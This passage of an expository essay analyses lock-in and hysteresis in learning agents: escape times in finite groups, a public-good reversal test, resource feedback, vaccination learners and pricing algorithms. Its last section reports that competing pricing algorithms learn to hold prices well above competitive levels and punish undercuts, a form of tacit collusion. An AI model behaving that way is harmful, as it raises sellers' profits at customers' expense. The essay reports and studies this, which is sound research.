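The equation describes a group so large that random choices average out. In a smaller group, enough learners may happen to try S in the same round to move the group across the border without a pulse.

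Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied finite groups in which agents move towards the more successful strategy but occasionally switch strategies at random. As long as these random switches continue, the group can leave any regime. When they are rare, the group spends almost all of its time, over the very long run, in the regimes that are hardest to leave.

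In a simple version of the technology example, each learner picks the technology that would have given it more reward in the previous round, but with probability 0.1 it picks the other one by mistake. The group escapes from W only if more than 40 per cent of learners make this mistake in the same round, and from S only if more than 60 per cent do.

| Group size | Average wait to leave W | Average wait to leave S |
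|---|---|---|
| 10 learners | 600 rounds | 110,000 rounds |
| 20 learners | 17,000 rounds | 250 million rounds |
| 50 learners | 270 million rounds | 2 billion billion rounds |

A group of ten would spend more than 99 per cent of its time on S and might discover it within an afternoon of simulation. A group of fifty with the same payoffs and error rate would look permanently stuck on W.

Boltzmann learners make a mistake less often when it loses them more. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) shows that the difficulty of leaving a regime then depends on the size of these losses as well as on the number of mistakes the group needs. The first learner to leave W loses 0.8, the next ones lose less, and the loss is zero at the border. These losses add up to a barrier of about 0.16 for each member of the group, compared with 0.36 for leaving S. At low temperatures, the expected wait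 grows roughly as e^(barrier/T), so doubling the number of learners or halving the temperature squares this factor.

Kreindler and Young (2013), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection*, point out that waiting times are enormous only when noise is extremely small. Groups can switch quickly if their members interact mainly with a few close neighbours, because a small cluster can change first and then spread the new behaviour. Kreindler and Young show that fully mixed populations can switch quickly too. This agrees with the technology example, where the barrier disappears above T = 0.29 and the time needed to leave W stops growing exponentially with group size.

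A regime may also become harder to leave the longer it lasts. Abbas (2026), in *Energy-fed commitment*, models a physical structure that settles into one of two states at random and stiffens each time it recovers from a disturbance. Each disturbance switched about 29 per cent of the simulated structures to the other state when they did not stiffen, but with stiffening the share that switched fell from 28 per cent at the first disturbance to about 0.01 per cent at the ninth.

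If the stiffening could grow without limit, some structures never reversed their choice, under conditions that Abbas states. If it levelled off, every structure eventually reversed, after an average of about 27 further disturbances at one limit and about 350 at a limit 75 per cent higher. The model is about materials, and nobody has shown that learners stiffen in this way, but it illustrates how a small change in an assumption can determine whether a choice lasts forever or only for a very long time.

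For learning agents, the corresponding assumption is that exploration continues. The result that every regime eventually ends depends on this, but many training schedules reduce exploration over time. Suppose the ten learners in the table make mistakes with probability 1/t in round t. The chance that five of them err in the same round then falls roughly as 1/t⁵. Summed over all rounds from the tenth onward, these chances come to less than 1 per cent, so a group still on W in round ten will almost certainly stay there for good.

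A claim that a regime is "effectively irreversible" has to state the group size, the amount of exploration, and the range and time tested. Leonardos and colleagues call the move to S "irreversible", and in their equation no change of temperature undoes it. But in a group of ten learners that keep making mistakes one time in ten, chance alone undoes it after about 110,000 rounds.

### What the remedy costs

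The group can leave W only if most of its learners explore at the same time. While more than 60 per cent of the group is on W, W gives the higher reward, so even an explorer chooses it at least half the time. If the other learners always choose the option with the higher reward, more than 80 per cent of the group has to explore to bring the share on W below 60 per cent. With two learners, one explorer was enough because it was the other's whole environment. In a large group, a lone learner that chooses at random gets about 0.4 per round instead of 0.8, and the others stay on W.

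A developer who controls all the agents can raise their temperature. For people and companies, Leonardos and colleagues suggest a temporary tax on the payoffs from both technologies. Choices depend on payoffs divided by temperature, so a tax that halves every payoff has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

However, the tax may have to be very high. If the group's normal temperature is 0.1, raising it to an effective 0.29 takes a tax of about 66 per cent. If the normal temperature is 0.01, the tax has to be about 97 per cent. At exactly zero, no tax below 100 per cent works, because the learners always choose the better option, however small the difference. In the two-learner game, the pulse corresponds to an 80 per cent tax on the first learner, while the second pays 50 per cent throughout.

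The pulse also lowers the group's reward while it lasts, apart from any tax. Average payoff falls from 0.8 to about 0.54 just before the W regime vanishes. It reaches a low of about 0.4 when the group is almost evenly split, then rises to 0.96 and, after cooling, to 1. The group needs two rounds on S to make up for each round at the lowest point.

If a planner limits this loss by raising the temperature only just past the critical value, the group stays near 82 per cent on W for a long time, because the force moving it away is still very weak. It passes through this stretch several times faster at T = 0.35 than at T = 0.30. If the planner lowers the temperature while 70 per cent of the group is still on W, the group goes back to W.

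Raising the temperature much further brings a different risk, because at very high temperatures the group splits almost evenly whatever the payoffs are. If W costs only 0.02 more than S, about 49 per cent of the group is on W at T = 1, and the border at T = 0 is 51 per cent. In a group of 100, ordinary random variation is about five percentage points, so sudden cooling could leave the group on either technology. Gradual cooling lets the group move further towards S before exploration stops.

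Leonardos and colleagues contrast the pulse with permanent subsidies, which are expensive and open to abuse. But a temporary subsidy also works here, as it did on the island. At T = 0, a bonus of slightly more than 0.8 for using S is enough. Unlike a subsidy, the pulse does not require the planner to favour one technology openly, which may make it easier to defend politically. The planner still has to know that the safer technology is the better one, or the pulse may leave the group worse off, as it did the stag hunters. A subsidy could lead the hunters back to stags, but no amount of exploration would.

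## Two learners sharing a resource that can collapse

In the technology example, a learner's payoff depended only on what the others were doing. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) gave two learners an environment that their choices could ruin. They then ran a reversal test by raising and lowering the discount factor, γ, which is the weight that agents give to later rewards.

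### A public good that can fail

The environment is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, each agent decides at every step whether to pay 5 into a common fund. The fund grows by a fifth and the agents split it equally, so each payment of 5 gives each agent 3. An agent's reward for the step is as follows.

| | Partner pays | Partner does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 1 | −2 |
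| Agent does not pay | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, an agent earns 2 more by not paying. Paying counts as cooperation and not paying as defection.

Each defector also adds 0.1 to the probability that the environment collapses at that step. Once it has collapsed, the environment is degraded and both agents get −5 per step, whatever they do. The probability of recovery is 0.01 per step, so recovery takes 100 steps on average. Two agents that always cooperate get 1 each per step indefinitely. If both always defect, the environment is degraded about 95 per cent of the time and each agent averages −4.8 per step.

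An agent's better choice depends on what its partner does. With γ = 0.75, if both agents cooperate, a single defection gains an agent 1.2 immediately, on average, because a collapse in the same step sometimes cancels the extra reward of 2. It also lowers the agent's expected later rewards by 1.75, so cooperating is better. If both agents defect, an agent gains 1.3 immediately by defecting rather than cooperating and loses only 0.74 in expected later rewards, so defecting is better. The later loss is smaller because the partner will probably soon ruin a prosperous environment anyway.

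### An equation for average learning

Learning by trial and error in this game is noisy. An agent may cooperate and then suffer a collapse that its partner caused, or defect many times without any collapse. After each step it computes a prediction error δ, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus its earlier estimate. Its probability X of choosing an action then changes by the rule

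new X = X e^(αδ) / Z,

where α sets the size of the change and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, replaced δ with its average over the partner's possible actions and the state changes that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. The resulting equation has no randomness and extends the learning equation from the technology example to environments that change state.

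*Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) lists three kinds of learner that the equation describes. One averages over an unlimited batch of stored experience before each update. Another gathers experience much faster than it changes its strategy. A third has a perfect model of the environment and of how the other agents currently behave, though not of how they learn.

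Researchers can use this equation to quickly calculate where a pair of learners will go from any starting point. But the equation leaves out chance, which can move real learners out of a regime.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, measured this effect by varying the batch size, the number of experiences a learner averages before each update. The noise in an update is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. In a Stag Hunt where the learners started by defecting, those with small batches rapidly switched to cooperation, while those with large batches stayed locked in defection.

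With the paper's payoffs and learning rate, its formula for rare exploration gives a time to leave defection that grows roughly as e^(0.625B), where B is the batch size. Adding 16 experiences to the batch makes that time about 20,000 times as long. The average equation corresponds to an infinite batch, so under it the learners never leave defection.

Geng and colleagues also simulated two learners in an environment that any defection degrades and only joint cooperation restores. With batches of 64, learners that initially preferred defection consistently learned to cooperate, although mutual defection was also a stable outcome of the average equation. Batch noise may not fully explain this, because the agents in these runs began by choosing at random and explored less over time. The Stag Hunt runs kept exploration constant, so they are better evidence for the effect of noise.

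### Two outcomes and the border between them

Barfuss and colleagues followed the average equation from many starting strategies at γ = 0.75. In every case, the two agents ended up either both cooperating or both defecting. The payoffs imply that two identical learners end up cooperating if they start by cooperating more than about 61.5 per cent of the time, and defecting if they start by cooperating less than that.

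The border shifts to lower levels of cooperation as the agents become more patient. Identical learners have to start above 85 per cent cooperation at γ = 0.7, above 40 per cent at γ = 0.8 and above 21 per cent at γ = 0.85.

Barfuss and colleagues ran the equation from 250 random starting strategies at each of 31 discount factors to see how the outcomes vary with patience. They report that all pairs defect below about 0.7, all cooperate above about 0.85, and both outcomes are possible in between. The exact limits, calculated from the payoffs, are slightly further apart, at 0.67 and 0.91, but near those limits one basin of attraction is so small that random starts seldom fall in it.

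The border between starting points that lead to cooperation and those that lead to defection is sharp. In one set of runs at γ = 0.75, one learner always started with a 95 per cent probability of cooperating, and the researchers varied the other's starting probability. Both learners ended up defecting when the second started at 0.1647584, and cooperating when it started at 0.1647587.

These runs also indicate what would happen in a fresh-learner test, where a newcomer that cooperates half the time joins an experienced partner. If the partner cooperates 95 per cent of the time, the pair starts well above the border, and both learn to cooperate. If the partner almost always defects, the pair starts below it, and both learn to defect. The partner's policy is therefore enough to pass either regime on to a newcomer. The environment cannot preserve a regime, because it always recovers eventually,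 and the probability of recovery does not depend on what the agents did before.

### Slower learning near the border

The two pairs that started closest to the border appeared to have settled after about 180 steps and hardly changed for more than 200 steps after that. Then one pair moved to full cooperation and the other to full defection.

The delay occurs because a pair near the border first moves towards the point where cooperating and defecting are equally good. Each agent has almost no incentive to change there. The remaining imbalance is small and grows in proportion to its size, so it takes many steps to become visible. An experimenter who stopped after 300 steps would have reported that the agents had learned a stable mixture of cooperation and defection.

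Complex systems researchers call this effect *critical slowing down*. In Barfuss's measurements, pairs at the border took about ten times as long to settle as pairs that started near full cooperation, and about four times as long as pairs in which the second learner started near full defection.

Learning also slows near a threshold where the regime changes. Averaged over random starts, it took about twice as long at a discount factor of 0.75 as at small discount factors, and about ten times as long as at high ones. Experimenters therefore need to wait longest near the threshold. A fixed number of training steps that is enough elsewhere can be too few there, and the regime will then seem to last longer than it does.

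### The reversal test

In the reversal test, the discount factor rose from 0.6 to just under 0.9 in increments of 0.005, then fell by the same increments. The pair learned for up to 2,500 steps at each value. It started with random strategies at the first value and, at each later value, with the strategies it had reached at the previous one.

The agents first learned to defect, and they kept defecting as the discount factor rose to about 0.83, where they suddenly switched to almost complete cooperation. As the discount factor fell again, they kept cooperating until about 0.71 (rounded to 0.7 in the main article), then abruptly returned to defection. Between the two thresholds, their behaviour depended on whether the discount factor was rising or falling.

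The agents return to defecting before the discount factor falls back to its starting value of 0.6, so this is hysteresis and not permanent lock-in. If the test had started at 0.75, the agents would have been defecting at the start and cooperating when the discount factor returned to 0.75. Cooperation would then have been locked in at the original conditions, but lowering the discount factor to about 0.71 would still have undone it.

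Cooperation lasts on the way down because each agent does better by cooperating as long as its partner does. Both get close to 1 per step instead of about −4.8, so neither is trapped in a bad strategy. Agents still defecting at 0.8 on the way up are stuck, because both would gain by switching together but either would lose by switching alone.

Barfuss's code makes one sweep at one speed, so that sweep alone cannot show whether the gap only reflects slow adaptation. But a slower sweep of the average equation would show nearly the same gap. In this version of the equation, an agent's existing preference fades by 1 per cent per step unless current rewards renew it, so almost nothing of an outdated preference remains after 2,500 steps. Solving the equation for its resting points also gives two stable regimes at every discount factor between about 0.71 and 0.83.

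In a very slow sweep, noisy learners could have time to cross the border by chance, which would narrow the gap. Anyone testing this with real learning algorithms would need to report the batch size and the time spent at each value, along with the two thresholds.

### How exploration changes the thresholds

Barfuss set the amount of exploration by trial and error, using a temperature of 1/60 on a scale where rewards are averages per step. This choice affects the result, so the next table gives the thresholds that the average equation implies for two identical learners at other temperatures.

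| Temperature | Cooperation can last down to | Defection can last up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 1/60 (used in the test) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 1/30 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 1/15 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Doubling exploration halves the gap, and doubling it again almost closes it. In a cooperating pair, an exploring agent sometimes defects, which makes the environment less secure and cooperation less valuable to its partner. In a defecting pair, occasional cooperation makes prosperity last longer and therefore more worth protecting, so exploration leads pairs to abandon either strategy sooner.

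The table also shows what a temporary rise in exploration would do, as in the technology example. At a discount factor of 0.8, a large enough rise removes the defecting regime, and the pair will still be cooperating after exploration falls again. At 0.75, it removes the cooperating regime instead. The outcome switches at a discount factor of about 0.78, where the border between the basins lies at 50 per cent cooperation.

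*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* reports a similar result for a related game with a discount factor of 0.9. About half of the possible starting strategies led to cooperation when exploration was weak, and all of them did when it was moderate. Increasing exploration further made the agents cooperate less, because it also weakened their preference for cooperation.

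### Probabilities stuck at 0 or 1

For the reversal test, Barfuss switched learning algorithms for a technical reason that matters to any test of lock-in. The earlier runs used actor-critic learning without an exploration term. In this method, one part of the agent estimates how good its situation is, and another adjusts the probabilities of its actions. The reversal test used SARSA, which learns a value for each action and, in this version, never stops exploring.

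The problem arises because the update rule multiplies the probability of an action by some factor. If the probability is 0, it stays at 0 whatever the factor is, and the probability of the only other action stays at 1. The agent then cannot change its behaviour, even if the rewards clearly favour doing so.

In the 2019 paper, Barfuss and colleagues show this in a version of Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Two actor-critic learners with a high learning rate settled into a pattern that gave one a reward of 1 per step and the other 0. The losing agent could have gained by changing its action, and its prediction error pointed that way, but the probability of its current action had already reached 1.

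A probability does not have to reach 0 exactly to cause trouble. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of cooperating, and D the current advantage of cooperating over defecting. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* derives the equation

dz/dt = D − ηz,

where η (eta) is the strength of exploration. If η is 0, z is the running total of all past advantages. An agent that has seen defection pay better for 10,000 steps then needs another 10,000 steps of equally strong evidence for cooperation just to get back to where it started. With exploration, old preferences fade over a period of about 1/η, and the agent keeps a strong preference only while current rewards support it.

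Barfuss therefore points out that a reversal test can reveal hysteresis only if the agents keep some exploration. Without it, the pair would learn to defect at low discount factors and might keep defecting as the factor rose to 0.9 and fell again, so the switching threshold would never appear. An observer could mistake this for very strong lock-in, although a fresh pair trained at 0.9 would almost always learn to cooperate. The learning rule alone would keep each agent in the old pair defecting, even if its partner stopped.

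### Many learners and a resource they can restore

Two agents are the smallest possible group, and each has a large effect on the environment. Geng and colleagues derive how this influence shrinks in larger groups. In their game, the chance of collapse equals the share of the group that defects, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Full cooperation is stable only if the group size k satisfies

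k < r + γ(r − s),

where r and s are the factors by which the common fund grows in the prosperous and degraded environments. With the values they simulated, 2.8 and 1.2, even very patient agents can sustain full cooperation only in groups of up to four.

Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, study much larger groups, typically 1,000 learners on a network, in which each learner plays only with its neighbours. All of them affect one shared resource, n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). If x is the average probability of cooperating, the resource changes at the rate

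dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ (theta) is the strength with which cooperation restores the resource compared with the damage from defection. The resource grows when x is above 1/(1 + θ). At θ = 2, one third of choices have to be cooperative.

Both learners use Q-learning, like those in the technology example. They do not observe the resource or plan ahead, and the resource affects them only by changing their payoffs. Wang and colleagues compare two ways this can happen.

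- **Compensating feedback.** Cooperation pays better than defection when the resource is below one half, and worse when it is above. If the resource runs low, learners start to cooperate and restore it. If it becomes abundant, they start to defect and use it up.
- **Reinforcing feedback.** Cooperation pays better when the resource is above one half. An abundant resource encourages cooperation, which keeps it abundant, and a scarce one encourages defection, which depletes it further.

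With reinforcing feedback, some groups ended with high cooperation and an abundant resource, and others with low cooperation and a depleted one. With compensating feedback and a slowly changing resource, groups that started with different estimates and resource levels gradually approached similar levels of cooperation.

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether early learning pushes cooperation past the growth threshold while enough of the resource remains. If learners start with low estimates for cooperation, they defect, the resource shrinks, and the falling payoff from cooperation seems to confirm their estimates. Making cooperation more effective at restoring the resource helps, but a group that started with little cooperation and little resource still depleted it at θ = 2.

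How fast the resource responds also matters. If the resource starts at 0.5, 20 per cent of choices are cooperative and θ = 2, the formula gives a rate of change of −0.1. A resource that responds at a tenth of this rate loses 0.01 in the first round of learning, so the learners have time to discover that cooperation brings more reward. At ten times the rate, it would lose 1, more than the whole stock, before they had learned anything.

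Wang and colleagues found this pattern in groups that started with little cooperation under reinforcing feedback. At the slowest of the four speeds they tried, the group learned to cooperate and the resource became abundant. At the three faster speeds, the resource ran out and cooperation stayed low.

At the fastest speed, the resource also ran out under compensating feedback. The learners then started to cooperate, since cooperation gives the highest reward when the resource is depleted, but the resource never recovered. The model assumes that the resource's rate of change contains the factor n, so a resource at exactly 0 cannot grow, however many agents cooperate.

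This depletion is irreversible only because of how the equations are written, whereas Barfuss's environment always recovers eventually. If the depleted resource regrew even slightly, for instance from seeds that arrived from elsewhere, the cooperating learners under compensating feedback could restore it. Under reinforcing feedback, learners in a depleted environment prefer to defect, so they would probably use up the new growth.

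Wang and colleagues did not run a reversal test, so their two outcomes support only the weakest claim about lock-in. Their results for reinforcing feedback also come from a mean-field model, which replaces each learner's actual neighbours with the group average. When they checked this model against simulations of individual learners under compensating feedback, typical errors were about 0.01 on scales from 0 to 1. Under that feedback, a small error fades as all groups approach similar levels. Near a border between two outcomes, an error of the same size could make the model predict the wrong outcome for a group.

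## Vaccination choices in a network of learners

When more people are vaccinated, an unvaccinated person is less likely to catch the disease and so has less reason to get vaccinated. In the resource model, this kind of compensating feedback made groups with different histories converge. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (McWhorter and Fu, 2025) nevertheless reports that vaccination among simulated learners follows one path as its cost rises and another as it falls. The paths could differ because vaccination can settle at more than one lasting level for the same cost, or because the learners adjust slowly.

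### From choices to infections and back

Each agent has four neighbours and decides at the start of each season whether to vaccinate. Vaccination has a relative cost r, infection has a cost of 1, and an unvaccinated agent that stays healthy has no cost. A negative r means vaccination brings a reward, such as a subsidy. The vaccine protects perfectly.

An epidemic then spreads through the network. At each time step, an unvaccinated agent with m infected neighbours catches the disease with probability

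1 − (1 − β)^m.

With β = 0.4, as in the main reversal test, the risk is 40 per cent with one infected neighbour and 64 per cent with two. Infected agents recover with probability 0.1 per step and stay immune for the rest of the season, which ends when nobody is infected.

Agents learn by Q-learning and choose by the same temperature rule as the technology users, but each agent also observes how many of its neighbours are vaccinated. This number is the agent's state, and the agent keeps separate estimates for each state. After each season it updates the estimate for the action it took, moving it a tenth of the way (the learning rate, α, is 0.1) towards payoff + γ × (highest Q in the next state), where γ is 0.8. The agents' choices determine how far the disease spreads, which determines what vaccination is worth and so changes their next choices.

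At a constant cost of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.01, an average of 91.3 per cent of agents ended up vaccinating, and epidemics almost disappeared. McWhorter and Fu regard this as nearly optimal because it is close to the herd immunity threshold of 11/12, or 91.7 per cent, which they take from a standard formula. But that threshold is for a disease in which each case would infect 12 others, and each agent here has only four neighbours to infect.

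Even at a constant cost, the agents vaccinate more than their own interests justify, so many have not learned the best reply to their surroundings. The 8.7 per cent who are unvaccinated can be neighbours to at most 35 per cent of the group, so more than half of all agents are vaccinated and have only vaccinated neighbours. Each of these agents could save 0.1 per season by stopping, with no risk unless an outbreak started with that agent.

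### Raising and lowering the cost

In the reversal test, the cost of vaccination starts below zero, rises to positive values and falls again. Everyone vaccinates while the cost is negative. Uptake stays near 100 per cent for a while after the cost becomes positive, then declines. As the cost falls, uptake stays low at costs where it had earlier been high, and recovers late.

McWhorter and Fu plot these loops at temperatures of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. They give no numerical thresholds for the fall or the recovery, and do not report how many seasons the agents spent at each cost. In their conclusion, they write that the loop first grows as the temperature rises, then shrinks until the two paths coincide, but in another passage they mention only the shrinking. At still higher temperatures, uptake moves towards an even split, as it did in the technology example.

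### Is the discount rate responsible?

McWhorter and Fu attribute the lag to "inertia" caused by the discount rate, and to agents' memories of past costs. However, the discount rate determines how much agents value future rewards, while how long they remember past rewards depends mainly on the learning rate. At a learning rate of α = 0.1, an old estimate retains just under half its weight after seven updates.

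A higher discount factor γ slows this process because each update includes the agent's estimate for the next season, which may be out of date. An agent that repeats one action in one state needs about 34 seasons to halve its error at γ = 0.8, compared with seven at γ = 0. But γ should have little effect on which action the agent ends up preferring. Vaccination gives no protection in later seasons, so the future is worth the same after either choice, apart from any influence on what the neighbours do next.

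A more likely cause of long delays is that these agents, like any ordinary Q-learner, update only the estimate for the action they take, so an unvaccinated agent can discover that vaccination has become cheaper only by getting vaccinated.

Under the choice rule, this delay depends strongly on temperature. The table gives the average number of seasons before an agent tries the action with the lower estimate.

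| How much lower the estimate is | T = 0.01 | T = 0.02 | T = 0.04 | T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 149 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 149 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 485 million | 22,000 | 149 | 56 |

An agent usually has to try vaccinating more than once before it learns to prefer it. Suppose its estimate for vaccinating is 0.05 below its estimate for not vaccinating, but a fall in cost has made vaccinating 0.05 better. Each try closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the correct value, so the agent needs seven tries before it prefers vaccinating. Seven tries take about 250 seasons at a temperature of 0.01 and about 19 at 0.05. The agent also has to relearn the estimate separately for each number of vaccinated neighbours.

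If this explanation is right, agents should respond faster to a rise in the vaccine's cost than to a fall. Vaccinated agents pay for the vaccine every season, so a rise lowers their payoffs directly. Because unvaccinated agents don't pay for it, a fall doesn't change their payoffs until a neighbor starts vaccinating.

In an appendix, McWhorter and Fu vary the discount factor instead of the cost and again find a loop that shrinks as temperature rises. In those runs α was 1, so each update completely replaced the old estimate, and slow averaging of past rewards cannot explain the loop. The cause must be either estimates that agents had not recently updated or a pattern of choices that neighbours sustained among themselves.

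Two changes to the simulation would test this. The first is to set γ to 0, so that agents ignore future rewards. If the loop remained, the discount rate could not be its main cause. The second is to make agents forget. In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) describe a form of Q-learning, first developed to model rodents, in which the estimates for untried actions drift towards a baseline value. They extended it to neural networks, and this version improved on the underlying algorithms in all six changing environments they tested.

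In the vaccination game, no payoff is above zero when the cost is positive, so a baseline of zero would be optimistic, and agents would keep returning to whichever action they had neglected. If the loop then shrank sharply, that would show that outdated estimates had kept it wide.

### Why more exploration could first widen the loop

Delay can also explain why the loop might grow before it shrinks. At very low temperatures, agents may explore so little that they barely respond during the sweep, so uptake follows nearly the same flat path in both directions. With a little more exploration, agents respond late and the paths separate. With even more exploration, they keep up with changes in the cost and the paths come together again.

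A simple magnet behaves in the same way. Dhar and Sabhapandit (2025), in *Hysteresis in magnets*, analyse a single magnetic spin that responds at rate k to a field that oscillates at rate ω. It has only one resting state at each field strength, yet it traces a loop whose area is proportional to

kω / (k² + ω²).

The area is largest when the two rates are equal, and only about a fifth as large if the spin responds ten times faster or slower than that. Raising the learners' temperature at a fixed sweep speed corresponds roughly to raising k. Delay alone would therefore produce a loop that widens and then disappears, although such a loop does not rule out a second stable state.

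### What a slower sweep would show

The last step of the reversal test is to repeat the sweep more slowly, to distinguish delay from lasting regimes. Ghosh and Das (2025), in *Dynamic hysteresis and transitions controlled by asymmetry in potential*, call a loop *dynamic* if it vanishes when the condition changes extremely slowly, and *static* if it remains.

When the sweep is slow enough, the loop area of a system with one resting state, such as the single spin, is proportional to the sweep speed. For a system with two stable states and no noise, Dhar and Sabhapandit give the area as a constant plus an excess proportional to the two-thirds power of the speed. The invented example below starts with identical loops.

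| Sweep speed | Loop area with delay only | Loop area with two stable states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1/10 | 0.010 | 0.069 |
| 1/100 | 0.001 | 0.062 |

An observer could not tell the two systems apart at the original speed, but at a hundredth of that speed, one loop has almost disappeared and the other is close to its permanent area of 0.06.

Experimenters cannot sweep infinitely slowly, so they have to extrapolate. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for five magnetic materials in *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis*, using field frequencies from 50 to 3,000 hertz. They found that, because of random fluctuations, the excess shrinks only with the cube root of the speed below a certain speed, so a sweep ten times slower roughly halves it. Learners need not follow the same power laws as magnets, but the test is still to measure the loop at several speeds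 and estimate what would be left at zero speed.

As in the resource game, chance crossings between stable states can eventually close even a static loop, though Dhar and Sabhapandit show that this happens extremely slowly in large magnets. For learners that keep exploring, "lasting" has to mean lasting far longer than they take to update their estimates. That comparison may be impractical at a temperature of 0.01, where an agent can go thousands of seasons before trying the other action once. The test would be easier at 0.02 or 0.04, where agents try both actions more often.

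McWhorter and Fu do not compare sweep speeds, so their paper does not show which kind of hysteresis they found. They call the system bistable, but they also conclude that the time learners take to converge depends on their path, which describes a delay.

The payoffs suggest that delay accounts for much of the loop. Full vaccination cannot be an equilibrium when vaccination has a positive cost, because an agent whose neighbours are all vaccinated would gain by stopping, unless it were likely to be the first case. The part of the upper path where everyone still vaccinates despite a positive cost should therefore shrink if agents have enough time to try not vaccinating.

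A smaller gap could remain because of which agents are vaccinated. For example, consider a ring of six agents, each of which prefers to vaccinate only if at least one neighbour is unvaccinated. No agent wants to change if every second agent is unvaccinated, which gives an uptake of 50 per cent, or if only every third agent is, which gives 67 per cent. A rise and fall in cost could move a network from one such arrangement to another.

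### A weaker vaccine and two stable levels

A related model gives stronger evidence for two lasting levels of uptake. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) simulates 1,000 people who copy the choices of others with higher payoffs. The vaccine is imperfect, and in one test it reduces the rate of transmission to a vaccinated person by 40 per cent.

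They raised the cost of vaccination and then lowered it, starting each run from the result of the previous one. Uptake collapsed abruptly above one cost and recovered only below a lower one. They also solved the equations for the resting points and found two stable levels of uptake between the thresholds. This analysis, which the Q-learning study lacks, shows that changing the cost more slowly would not by itself close the gap.

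The imperfect vaccine makes the feedback reinforcing. The standard formula for epidemic size gives these risks of infection with the transmission and recovery rates of that test.

| | Unvaccinated person | Vaccinated person | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else vaccinates | 89.3% | 73.8% | 15.5 points |
| Everybody else vaccinates | 76.7% | 58.3% | 18.4 points |

The vaccine prevents more infections per person when everybody vaccinates, because exposure is lower, than when nobody else does and the epidemic is so large that the vaccine often fails. If vaccination costs 17 per cent as much as infection, it is worthwhile only when others vaccinate too. With a perfect vaccine against the same disease, the benefit would fall from 89.3 points to zero once 60 per cent of people were vaccinated, so uptake would settle at one level for each cost.

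### What follows for vaccination policy

Fu and colleagues point to a real case of slow recovery. Uptake of the whooping cough vaccine in England and Wales fell to 30 per cent in 1978 and did not reach 91 per cent until 1992. Hysteresis could have contributed, but since uptake did recover after 14 years, a long delay could also explain the pattern.

How a health agency should respond to low uptake depends on the cause. If uptake is low only because people are slow to learn, the agency can keep the cost at its old level and help them learn sooner that vaccination is worthwhile. If low uptake is a stable regime, waiting will not help, and the agency has to lower the cost below the return threshold, at least temporarily.

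McWhorter and Fu recommend early intervention and better education about vaccine risks. Their simulation only weakly supports specific measures because they did not fit it to people's behaviour. All the agents are alike, have four neighbours and may need hundreds of seasons to change strategy, whereas a parent makes only a few such decisions. The agents learn how expensive or risky a vaccine is only by taking it. People can hear from a doctor that a vaccine is free or safer than they thought, and how quickly they respond depends partly on their trust in the doctor, which the model leaves out.

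## Pricing algorithms that hold prices above the competitive level

Many online shops and petrol stations use software to set their prices. In simulations, competing sellers that each use a learning algorithm often end up charging well above the competitive price, although nobody instructs them to cooperate and they cannot communicate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) classes this as tacit collusion, in which sellers reach a non-competitive outcome without any agreement. This raises the sellers' profits at their customers' expense.

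### Two sellers that learn to charge more

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both choose one of 15 prices at the same time, and the cheaper product attracts more buyers. When both charge the competitive price of about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price.

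The demand formula gives each seller a profit of 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. If both charge the monopoly price, one can earn 0.41 for a single period by cutting its price to 1.66. But if both then charge the competitive price for even one period, that seller loses 0.11, more than the 0.07 it gained. High prices can therefore last if each algorithm has learned that low prices follow an undercut.

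Each seller uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, which is just enough memory to respond to a price cut. There are 225 possible pairs and 15 prices to choose from, so each algorithm estimates 3,375 values. It begins by choosing prices at random, and the share of random choices shrinks steadily. In the main experiment, this share is about 37 per cent after 250,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. A session ends when neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

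The researchers measured the result as a *profit gain*, the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers obtain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, the profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main experiment, it averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions, so each seller earned about 44 per cent more than under competition.

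Without any memory of past prices, the algorithms learned roughly competitive prices. When they gave future profits little weight, with a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Up to 12 percentage points of that gain could come from the coarse list of prices, which does not contain the exact competitive price.

### What a forced price cut shows

Once the algorithms had settled, Calvano and colleagues took control of one seller for a single period and cut its price. In sessions where both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its own price in response by about 13 per cent, to around 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, usually reaching the old level within five to seven periods. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent.

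This return shows that the two strategies sustain the high prices without outside help. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices returned to the same level from all 225 possible pairs of starting prices.

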